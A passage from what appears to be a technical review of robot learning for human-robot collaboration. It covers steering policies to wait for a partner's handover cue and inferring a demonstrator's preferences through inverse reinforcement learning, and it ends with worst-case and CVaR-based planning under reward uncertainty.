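With λ = 2, a chunk with the top score counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one that scores zero. Finally, the robot carries out the highest-scoring candidate.

That last choice is more cautious than the weighting. If the unsteered policy would produce a moving chunk nine times out of ten, the chance that all 16 independent candidates are moving chunks is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so the robot would usually still wait. It hands over the tool only when the policy almost never produces a waiting chunk.

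Noise can still make the arm drift out of the radius, where the steering switches off. So the program also shifts the commanded positions partway back towards the waiting position. It does this only when at least one candidate stays nearby, so the shift stops once the partner's signal is clear. Xu and colleagues first tried favouring slow movements, but that interfered with delicate handling, which also has to be slow.

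In a test on the radio task, the partner sat still for five minutes while the robot waited to hand something over. With an execution horizon of 12 actions, the unsteered policy committed prematurely 7 times on average, and the gripper drifted 99 cm in total. With the remedy, the policy made no premature commitments and the gripper drifted 6 cm.

These averages come from two trials each. Ten minutes without an error is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 18 an hour. Xu and colleagues also ran a larger test, with eight trials per condition. At the same horizon, premature commitments were much rarer in this test even without the remedy. They averaged 0.2 per trial without it and 0.1 with it, or about two incidents in total versus one. The benefit was clear at a horizon of 16, where the average fell from 2.8 to zero. Wandering fell sharply at both horizons. The partner stayed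 still in these tests, and Xu and colleagues observed more false starts when people moved around.

Steering also slows the robot down. Over 50 handovers, its average reaction time was 0.403 seconds with steering and 0.285 seconds without. Computing 16 candidates adds only about 0.02 seconds, so most of the delay probably comes from the preference for waiting.

### Faster work, more bumped hands

Sixteen people then built the radio with the robot twice, once with a horizon of 4 and no steering, and once with a horizon of 12 and steering. Everyone finished both times, and the robot made no premature commitments in either version. The long horizon with steering was faster and led to fewer failures that required someone to reset the robot, though it caused more small mistakes, such as grasps that had to be repeated. Eleven of the 16 people preferred it.

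The faster version also bumped people's hands more often, with eight bumps compared to one (an average of 0.5 per session compared to 0.06). Most were light touches, nobody was hurt, and nobody complained in the interviews. This may be acceptable with a screwdriver, but it is more of a problem with coffee, which a light touch can spill.

Reduced reactivity is a plausible cause. The robot ran at one and a half times the demonstrated speed, or 15 actions a second, so 12 actions took 0.8 seconds and 4 actions took 0.27. A hand that moves 40 cm in the longer interval moves about 13 cm in the shorter one. The pull towards waiting positions is a less likely cause, because seven of the eight bumps happened outside the areas where it operates. Most of the bumps happened when people held out a hand near the edge of the camera's view and higher than in the demonstrations. Reduced reactivity and unfamiliar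 hand positions may both contribute, since an unfamiliar position makes the aim worse and a long horizon delays the correction.

The study cannot settle this, because the two versions differed in both horizon and steering. Xu and colleagues also compared many measures without correcting for their number, and the difference in bumps only just reached statistical significance. That difference is a good reason to test long horizons carefully near people's hands, but the eightfold ratio is too uncertain to rely on. The robot as a whole was also far from finished, since it failed about once per session and people rated its usability below average.

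### Learning from two people who carry a table

Joint carrying has no abrupt switch from waiting to helping. In *Diffusion Co-Policy for Synergistic Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Ng, Liu and Kennedy (2023) trained a policy on recordings of pairs of people carrying a table. The policy predicts a sequence of actions for both carriers, and the robot performs its own part before the policy predicts again. It did better than other learned methods, both in simulation and with real partners. The person and robot passed the lead back and forth and wasted little force pulling against each other.

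People carry tables in different ways. Ng (2023), in *Long-horizon prediction for human-robot collaboration*, found that mixture density models, which represent several possible actions at once, captured this variety but predicted whole sequences poorly, while the diffusion model could do both. *Co-GAIL* also learned from pairs of people, but trained a simulated human alongside the robot so that the robot could practise estimating its partner's hidden strategy.

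In such recordings each person is both demonstrator and partner, and no operator has to interpret someone else's intention while working a joystick. The table also helps reveal the partner's intention, because the robot's end moves when the partner turns left. Someone who will soon want a screwdriver, by contrast, may give no sign until their hand moves.

*COACT* (2026) shows how much a robot can gain from this physical link. Its humanoid bears about two-fifths of the vertical load and adapts that share to the partner, although the policy never observes the partner's forces. When trained without a responsive partner, the policy succeeded in about a third fewer carries and almost always failed when something disturbed it. Even the full version succeeded in only 84% of carries on the movements used in training and 47% on a more varied test set.

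*Robots that Collaborate* (2026) reports a similar weakness in pairs of robots. A robot that had practised only with human support adapted poorly when its learned partner ran late.

### Teaching a robot to wait

Xu and colleagues report that more recordings of waiting reduce false starts but do not eliminate them. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, had more success with training data alone. HABIT is a collection of more than 10,000 demonstrations, all with a person at the table. In an early version, the person pointed at an object immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot started before anyone had pointed. Song and colleagues then varied the delay before pointing, up to 30 seconds. The false starts stopped, and the new policy waited for up to four minutes.

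The two findings may be compatible. In the example above, 13 of 100 waiting images had a misleading chunk, but with a 30-second wait it would be 13 of 300. The early HABIT recordings also contained hardly any waiting, which is a different fault from leakage and easier to repair. The improvement was observed during development, not in a controlled trial. Starting before the partner had finished remained a typical failure in HABIT's joint tasks.

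Song and colleagues also told the robot's operators to act only on what they could see the partner do. An operator who knows the script may start moving the robot before the partner gives the cue, and the recording then shows the robot moving before anything has prompted it.

Most robot data contain even less waiting. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that demonstrations usually start with an instruction and end when the task is complete, and that some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. They gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in every run, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of runs. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. Extra training on examples of holding still prevented unrequested tasks when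 there was no real instruction, but it reliably kept the arm in place in only one of three training runs.

A robot that waits for its partner must also recognize when to act and then complete the task. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026) tested two policies on laboratory tasks in which the robot had to wait for a person to light a lamp or add a material at a random time unknown to the policy. Neither policy touched anything too early, but this caution did not help them notice the person's step or finish the job afterward.

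*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies, including a version of π0.5, with simulated people. The best success rate was 53% when the person showed the robot what to do, 50% when the two worked together, and 10% when the person got in the way. In the last two groups, the policies always did the steps in the right order, so they failed for other reasons, such as timing or trouble recovering from an interruption. Given these results, π0.5's perfect score on the blocks and the chair seems to apply only to cooperative people doing a familiar task.

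### A separate module for intentions?

An end-to-end policy maps images directly to actions, while the older approach uses a separate module to estimate the partner's intention and pass it to a planner. Intention recognition also matters to users. In a survey before the experiments in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), ten participants trusted a robot to do simple tasks but were less willing to work with it, apparently because they doubted that it could recognize their intentions.

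*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a modular system in which the robot has a list of possible goals and updates the probability of each as the person moves. The robot also predicts how its own choice of goal will affect the person's. In the model, people prefer goals that are close to them and far from the robot's goal, and they tend to stick with the goal they already have. A controller samples from these predictions to keep the chance of coming too close to the person below a set limit. An engineer can log the probabilities, check them against what people did, and require more certainty before the robot moves.

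The weak point of Pandya and colleagues' method is its assumption that the person and the robot both have a complete list of the possible goals in advance. When no goal on the list explains the person's movement well, the program classifies the person as undecided, and the robot tries to lead them towards an efficient choice. This is sensible if the list is complete. But if the person is bending down for a dropped pen, which isn't on the list, the same rule makes the robot more assertive when it should stop. Detecting that no listed goal fits is still valuable, and Xu and colleagues' policy has no similar check.

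End-to-end policies don't need a written list of intentions, but they still depend on the intentions and people in their training data. In *Robotic Assistant*, An, Yang and Katzschmann (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to pick up whichever of two cubes a person pointed at and hand it over. With a person who had not taken part in the training, it succeeded in one of ten trials and failed to recognise which cube the person meant in the other nine. They call this "trainer overfitting", although "trainer" here refers to the robot's partner, not the person who controlled the robot.

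Their model was also trained to predict the partner's hand position and the colour of the chosen cube, but they switched this output off in use. Its predictions were less accurate on a second person's data, so a version of this output might have helped detect when the robot was misreading a new partner.

Perception remains difficult even when a separate module handles it. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 12 people searched for hidden objects with a modular robot, and 96% of 75 trials succeeded, but the robot responded inappropriately 46 times. The modular design made it possible to locate the sources of these errors. The decision policy accounted for only 15% of them, and most of the others came from misheard speech, misread gestures or mistakes by the people themselves.

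In *IntentionVLA* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the model produces a short phrase about what it is going to do, such as moving towards the phone, before it generates the action. This takes up to 0.2 seconds. On indirect requests such as "I want to call my friend", the model succeeded 45% of the time, against 20% for π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. Another program could check the phrase before the arm moves, although the arm may not do what the phrase describes. The model also infers the person's intention from words, and that inference is easier to check than a guess based on how someone leans.

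Jang and colleagues argue that a robot should explicitly represent what it is about to do and whether to start now. One of their safeguards compares the chunks of actions that the policy predicts for the actual instruction and for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked on empty and meaningless instructions in five of the six policies tested. The safeguard needs no list of goals, but it checks only for an instruction and doesn't check whether the partner is ready.

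None of these studies compares a modular and an end-to-end design on the same task with the same people, so the argument that modules are safer still lacks direct evidence. The argument is good if the module can report that no known intention fits and the robot then does something harmless, such as waiting or asking. Otherwise, the module passes a wrong guess to the planner, labeled as a known intention.

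The decision to start also needs more protection than the rest of the task. In the chair task, the robot saved time by fetching tools while the person was still working, and a wrong guess there does little harm. A learned policy could likewise bring the coffee to a waiting position out of the colleague's reach, while a separate check keeps it there until the colleague holds out an open hand.

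## Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

A robot that times its handover perfectly must still choose a route across the table, and the right route depends on what the worker cared about while teaching. Classic inverse reinforcement learning assumes the reward's features are known and infers only their weights.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can do well without finding the right weights. Add up each feature over a whole trip, counting later moments slightly less, and average the result over many trips. This gives one total per feature. If μ(π) is the list of totals for a policy π, and w is the list of weights, the policy's average reward is

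w · μ(π),

which means each total times its weight, added together. Suppose the worker's trips average 40 for levelness and 25 for distance, and the robot finds a policy with the same totals. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the worker and the robot both earn 35.5. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, both earn 26.5. The robot earns as much as the worker whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to know them. If the two lists of totals differ by a distance of at most ε, the rewards also differ by at most ε, provided that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1.

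To find such a policy, the algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary one. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It repeats this until no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. The robot can then pick a policy from the list at random before each trip, with probabilities that make its average totals match the demonstrator's.

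Matching averages is a weak guarantee when someone is sitting at the table. If one policy passes 5 cm from the colleague and another passes 55 cm away, an even mixture of the two has the same average distance as a worker who always kept 30 cm away. The mixture and the worker get the same score under a reward that is linear in distance, but the mixture passes 5 cm from the colleague on half its trips. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer test the listed policies and choose one, which seems wiser near people.

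The guarantee also depends on having the right features. If the worker cared about the laptop and no feature measures the distance to it, the robot can match every total while carrying coffee over the keyboard. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest reward that the listed features fail to express. That is reassuring if the missing feature represents a mild preference, but if it represents scalding someone, the loss can be in proportion to that harm. Adding features helps only up to a point. If every state has its own feature, nothing is missing, but the robot can match the totals only by visiting each state as often as the worker did, which is close to copying.

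As with plain copying, the robot does well only by the demonstrator's standards. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" one that meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, and its nasty driver collided slightly more than the demonstrator had. In another style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The weights behind the learned policy gave collisions a small positive value, as if the demonstrator had slightly preferred them. This doesn't contradict Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which guarantees nothing about the weights, but it shows how easily a driver's inattention to other cars can be mistaken for a preference for hitting them.

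### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A robot that has to plan for a rearranged table needs to know the reward itself, but demonstrations rarely identify a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which formally introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

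Part of this ambiguity is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the ranking of routes. More varied demonstrations can remove another part, for instance if someone moves a laptop that always stood next to the colleague.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward can be good enough if it only has to help the robot imitate, whereas learning a person's real preferences requires the right one. The coffee robot only has to imitate at first, but it needs to know what the person actually wants as soon as the colleague changes seats. There is no general limit on how badly a slightly wrong reward can turn out in a new setting, because some settings magnify small differences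 between the learned reward and the true one.

### Spreading probability over paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a related ambiguity. Many different ways of choosing paths at random would match the worker's feature totals. They pick the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow, because any other would favour some paths for reasons that are not in the data. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

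P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w),

where f(path) lists the path's feature totals and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Training compares the demonstrator's average totals with the model's. If the demonstrator kept further from the colleague than the model's paths do, the weight on distance goes up. The weights stop changing when the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. The result is a single randomised policy rather than a collection of policies to choose from.

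Ziebart and colleagues tested this on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. This modest improvement measures how well the model predicts drivers, but nobody asked them whether the learned weights described what they wanted.

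Adding one parameter turns the formula into a general model of how people choose. In this noisily rational model, the probability of an action or path is proportional to exp(β × reward), where the rationality parameter β describes how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the highest-reward option. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to people guiding a robot arm with seven joints, since few people can move such an arm along exactly the path they have in mind.

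Whether the model scores whole paths or single actions affects what the robot infers. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that scores whole paths gives each route a probability of one third. A model that scores single actions splits the probability at each junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. A robot using the second model could mistake this effect of the road layout for a preference of the driver's.

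### Keeping every explanation, with a probability

Maximum-entropy learning usually returns one set of weights. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that demonstrations contain too little information for a single answer, and proposed keeping a probability for every possible reward function. For whole paths, the calculation is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / Z(R) ].

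D is the set of demonstrations, ξᵢ is the path of the i-th one, and R(ξᵢ) is its total reward if R is what the person wants. Z(R) is the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over all the paths the person could have taken. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any demonstrations, and P(R | D) is the posterior, its probability after them. Ramachandran and Amir's own version scores single actions by the highest total reward the person could still get after each one.

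In the coffee scene, suppose the robot considers two routes, wide and direct, and two explanations, each with a prior of 0.5. If the worker cares about distance from the colleague, the wide route scores 0 and the direct route −2. If the worker cares only about speed, the wide route scores −1 and the direct route 0.

With β = 1, a worker who cares about distance takes the wide route with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. A worker who cares only about speed takes it with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.27. After one wide demonstration, the probability that the worker cares about distance is therefore

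0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

With β = 0.1, the two kinds of worker take the wide route with probabilities 0.55 and 0.48, so the same demonstration is weak evidence and the posterior rises only to 0.54.

Suppose the worker cares about distance but carelessly takes the direct route once. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to "cares about distance" after different sets of demonstrations, starting from 0.5 each time.

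| Demonstrations | Robot assumes β = 0.1 | Robot assumes β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One wide | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| One direct | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| One wide, one direct | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 55 wide, 45 direct | 0.76 | less than 0.0000001 |

A robot that assumes β = 1 lowers its estimate from 0.5 to 0.14 after a single lapse, while one that assumes β = 0.1 hardly changes its estimate. At β = 5, which describes a nearly perfect demonstrator, the same lapse would lower the estimate to about one in 22,000. The worker did the same thing each time, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's assumption about how reliable people are.

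A robot that assumes a low β learns little even from good demonstrations, so a low β is not automatically safer. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) varied β in a simulated navigation task and found that the robot did best at an intermediate value. If the robot expected nearly random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same path, so it couldn't tell them apart.

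A posterior over reward functions does not determine how the robot should act. The robot can maximize the average reward, or it can give extra weight to the reward functions under which its plan would turn out worst, as in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020).

### Clumsy, inattentive or indifferent

The last row of the table shows a worse problem than a single lapse, because more data makes a robot that assumes the wrong β more confident in the wrong answer. A worker who cares about distance but chooses with β = 0.1, perhaps because the arm is hard to steer, takes the direct route in 45% of trips. After 100 such trips, a robot that assumes the right β gives distance a probability of about three in four, while one that assumes β = 1 is practically certain that the worker cares only about speed.

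Estimating β as well does not solve the problem, because β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product, like importance and attention in Merker and colleagues' model. A worker who loses 2 points on the direct route and chooses with β = 0.1 takes that route in 45% of trips, as does a worker who loses only 0.2 points and chooses with β = 1. The first cares a lot about the loss but has trouble with the arm, while the second is skilled and barely minds the loss.

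An inattentive worker can also produce this record, by forgetting about the colleague on some trips and keeping a careful distance on others. The robot should keep its distance from the colleague if the worker was clumsy or forgetful. If the worker was indifferent, the demonstrations give the robot little reason to do so, and any reason has to come from the colleague or from a safety rule. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) mention the clumsy case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, where they note that people unfamiliar with a robot arm's controls can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal.

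Outside information can resolve the ambiguity. An engineer could have the worker steer the empty arm along a marked line and measure how accurately they do it. This would estimate the worker's skill independently of what they want, though it would reveal little about their attention. Merker and colleagues address attention by allowing a separate β for each feature.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

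*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem arises much more generally. The paper describes a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns that reward into actions, including all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

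Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do. A sensible account is that the worker wants to avoid scalding the colleague and is fairly good at it. The reverse account is that the worker wants to scald the colleague but is so bad at it that every trip ends safely. It predicts exactly the same movements and takes hardly any longer to write down. Some useless accounts are even simpler, such as that the worker wants nothing and just happens to move this way, or that the worker values each movement for its own sake.

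Watching the worker at other tables doesn't help, because the reversed account predicts those movements equally well. This problem is therefore harder than the ambiguity between the laptop and the colleague. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wishes, and that observations alone cannot provide them.

Part of the argument is informal, since simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation, but the practical conclusion does not depend on that detail. Every working method already contains such an assumption. In the noisily rational model, the assumption is that people choose better actions more often, which is reasonable for a worker carrying coffee. But the demonstrations themselves will never show that the assumption is wrong, so a designer who adopts it should treat it as a design decision that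 could be mistaken.

### How wrong the model of people may be

People don't follow the noisily rational model exactly, and Skalse and Abate think an error-free model is unrealistic. It therefore matters whether a small error in modeling how people behave leads to only a small error in inferring what they want.

In the worst case, even a tiny error in the robot's model of the demonstrator can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet for whom the squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half its maximum possible value. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings. This is mathematically allowed but hard to imagine in a person, who would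 have to favour a 20.00 mm movement, for example, and almost never make one of 20.01 mm.

Hong and colleagues then exclude such cases. They assume, roughly, that making an outcome more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it turn away from it. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (average difference between the real person and the model),

where the difference is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of the person's actions depends on the reward. The bound is encouraging, since a better model of people gives a better guarantee about the reward. It is also weakest for inattentive demonstrators, because c is small if behaviour hardly responds to the reward.

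Tests in small simulated worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one that used recordings of real players, were consistent with the optimistic result. However, the theory assumes that the demonstrations would identify the right reward if the model of the person were correct. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates their main condition.

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a method that assumes the demonstrator's behaviour is perfectly optimal tolerates no error in that assumption, while one that assumes noisily rational behaviour tolerates many kinds of error. This is a good reason to allow for some noise even when the demonstrator is an expert.

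A noise model covers only random mistakes, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several such biases, including short-sightedness and too much optimism. When the robot treated a biased person as merely noisy, its estimate of what the person wanted was sometimes less accurate than the prior it had before seeing any demonstrations. When it knew the type of bias, even without the exact strength, it did better than with the noisy model.

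Some biases even made people's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality would have. In one example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether they prefer high or low speed, because merging early and staying in lane is best in both cases. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. These results come from simulations because, as Chan and colleagues note, nobody can directly observe what a real person wants, so the inferences could not be checked. A robot on a factory floor also has no direct access to what its teacher wants, and the teacher's bias is unknown too.

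### A person who teaches is not just working

The methods so far assume that the worker does the task as they would if the robot weren't watching. But a person who knows that a robot is learning may act differently. *Showing versus doing* reports two experiments in which people systematically changed their behaviour when teaching, and even standard inverse reinforcement learning did better with the altered demonstrations. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on meaning once both sides understand that one is showing the other something. For example, a worker might swing the cup much further out than necessary to make it obvious that the colleague matters.

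Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theory of this, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, describes teaching as a game between a person, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both receive the person's reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The robot doesn't adopt the person's wishes as its own. For example, if it notices that someone wants coffee every morning, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

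A person can sometimes teach a robot better by doing the task slightly worse. Suppose a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they earn only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes afterwards.

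Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to deliberately depart from expert behaviour. In their simulated navigation task, instructive demonstrations led to better results than expert ones across 500 randomly chosen rewards. A program generated the instructive demonstrations by calculating what the robot would infer from them. People can't do that calculation, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that they may find it easier to do the task well than to teach a robot optimally.

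The theory also covers interaction. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the robot watches passively in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but in the cooperative version it can act while it is still learning, for example by helping to prepare a meal before it knows which recipe the person has in mind. The computed solution assumes that both players follow a strategy they agreed on in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. The game also has only one human, who knows the whole reward, so it cannot represent the coffee scene, where the worker may know the rules of the workshop while only the colleague knows how close is too close.

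### Mistaking work for a lesson

A robot that expects teaching can draw stronger conclusions, but they may be wrong if the person was merely working. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the problem with a person who may or may not walk on the grass. A similar example is a worker carrying a cup of coffee past a closed laptop. The robot initially considers it equally likely that carrying the cup over the laptop is fine or forbidden. A worker who thinks it is fine goes over or around the laptop equally often when just working, but always goes over it when teaching, to show that this is allowed.

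The robot now sees one trip around the laptop. If it assumes that the worker was just working, the probability of "forbidden" rises to two thirds. If it assumes that the worker was teaching, the probability rises to one. Wrongly assuming that the worker was teaching makes the robot too cautious here, but the same mistake could lead it to treat a hurried trip past the colleague's elbow as a lesson that close passes are fine.

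Milli and Dragan prove that, on any task, a robot that treats teaching as ordinary work does at least as well as one that treats ordinary work as teaching. A "literal" robot, which assumes that people are just working, does as well as possible with people who are. It does at least as well with people who teach, because they choose demonstrations that help it. A robot that expects teaching can do no better than the literal robot with people who are just working.

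They also tested both robots on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of them knew that a learner would see their path. The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately even from the people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The model of a teacher fitted better than the model of someone just doing the task for only 70% of the people asked to teach. Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' actions better did not improve its inferences.

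These people were teaching another person on a screen, which is very different from guiding a heavy robot arm. Still, the literal assumption seems like the better default if the robot doesn't know why someone made a recording. Designers could also reduce this uncertainty by having the worker mark which recordings are lessons.

### Language models as a source of priors

All these methods need information beyond the demonstrations, and a prior is the natural way to add it. Ramachandran and Amir offered mathematical priors, such as one under which most states probably have little or no reward. Large language models can supply priors closer to common sense, such as that people generally don't want hot coffee near a colleague's face.

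In the coffee calculation, suppose such knowledge raises the prior for "cares about distance" from 0.5 to 0.9. One careless direct trip at β = 1 then leaves the probability at 0.59, compared with 0.14 before. The robot still learns from the lapse but no longer treats it as nearly decisive. If the worker does care only about speed, the higher prior makes the robot slower to learn that, which seems acceptable when the opposite mistake could burn someone.

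Masked IRL (Hwang et al., 2025) teaches a robot arm from a worker's demonstration and an accompanying instruction. A language model uses the instruction to mark which parts of the scene matter. If the instruction is "stay away from the laptop", the laptop's position should matter and the height of the table perhaps should not. Training then penalises the reward function whenever its score changes because of something marked as irrelevant. This rules out many accidental explanations of a single demonstration. For vague instructions such as "be careful", the language model also uses the demonstration to infer what the worker probably meant.

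A wrong mask is riskier than a wrong prior. Enough contrary evidence can override a prior of 0.9, whereas the penalty keeps pushing the reward function to ignore whatever the language model has marked as irrelevant, even if the demonstrations show that it matters. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" may not mention the colleague because keeping coffee away from people seems too obvious to say. If the language model therefore marks the colleague as irrelevant, training will push the robot to ignore the colleague, even though the worker's wide curve showed that it should keep its distance. A designer could prevent this by never allowing the mask to cover people, whatever the instruction.

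## Acting safely when several goals remain possible

In the coffee calculation, after one careless trip along the direct route, the robot assigns a probability of 0.14 to the worker caring about distance from the colleague and 0.86 to the worker caring only about speed. The robot then has to carry a cup itself. The direct route scores −2 if the worker cares about distance and 0 if the worker cares only about speed. The wide route scores 0 in the first case and −1 in the second.

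A robot that maximises the average score takes the direct route, which averages 0.14 × (−2) + 0.86 × 0 = −0.28, while the wide route averages −0.86. A robot that guards against the worst case takes the wide route, where the lowest possible score is −1 instead of −2. A compromise is to average only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10% by probability. Because "cares about distance" has a probability above 10%, the worst 10% of outcomes for the direct route all score −2. The worst 10% for the wide route average −1, so this robot also takes the wide route.

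### Recklessness and paralysis

Maximising the average is simple because the average of several reward functions is itself a reward function, so the robot can plan as usual. It works well when no single mistake does much harm, as when a vacuuming robot meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. It becomes reckless when a rare outcome is terrible. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that can cross a patch of grass which may hide mud or holes. Crossing has a 70% chance of a bonus of 40 or 50, a 20% chance of no effect, a 5% chance of a penalty of 40, and a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The average is +5, so the robot drives straight through, although the worst 10% of outcomes average −270.

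A robot can guard against the worst case without using probabilities, so its choice of policy doesn't depend on an accurate posterior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the policy that minimises the largest possible loss over all rewards that fit the evidence. If that loss is still too large, no policy is good enough and someone has to provide more information. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach that compares the robot with the demonstrator. In this game, an adversary picks the reward that most favours the demonstrator, and the robot picks the policy that does best against this choice. The resulting policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward the adversary could have picked.

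When a robot plans for the worst case, its typical failure is to do nothing. Suppose the robot also assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to the explanation that nobody should move the cup at all. Moving the cup would score −10 under that explanation, while leaving it in place scores −3 under the other two. The worst case is then −10 for either route and −3 for staying put, so the robot never delivers the coffee. A robot that averages over the worst 10% of cases scores the wide route at about −1.01, so it still delivers the coffee.

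Worst-case reasoning can also rank policies badly. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) compared three policies in a driving simulator, using one demonstration of collision-free driving. The worst-case bound on loss was 5.51 for a policy that never hit anything and 4.11 for one that deliberately hit other cars. The safe policy scored worse because it tended to stay in the right-hand lane, whereas the demonstrator had changed lanes at random, and the bound allowed for the possibility that the reward might depend only on this difference. A bound based on likely rewards ranked the safe policy first and the aggressive one last.

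Many popular methods pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and plan as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this a "best-case" approach because it works if the guess is right. Some methods have better rules for choosing the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, picks the reward under which several imperfect demonstrators most clearly outperform a poor baseline policy, but a robot that commits to one reward still has no protection if that reward is wrong.

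### Balancing the average against the worst tail

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of a range of scores. At a confidence level of α = 0.9, for example, value at risk (VaR) is the highest score that the policy reaches or beats with probability at least 0.9. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score in the worst 10% of cases.

VaR ignores how bad the tail is. If the probability of "cares about distance" were 4%, the direct route's VaR at α = 0.95 would be 0, and it would still be 0 if a close pass scored −2,000 instead of −2. The CVaR would be 0.04 × (−2) / 0.05 = −1.6, and it would fall to −1,600 with the harsher score. VaR is also computationally hard to optimise, while CVaR has a form that standard solvers can handle:

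CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

Here X is the uncertain score and σ is a trial cut-off for the tail. The formula subtracts the average shortfall below σ, multiplied by 1/(1 − α). The best cut-off is usually the VaR.

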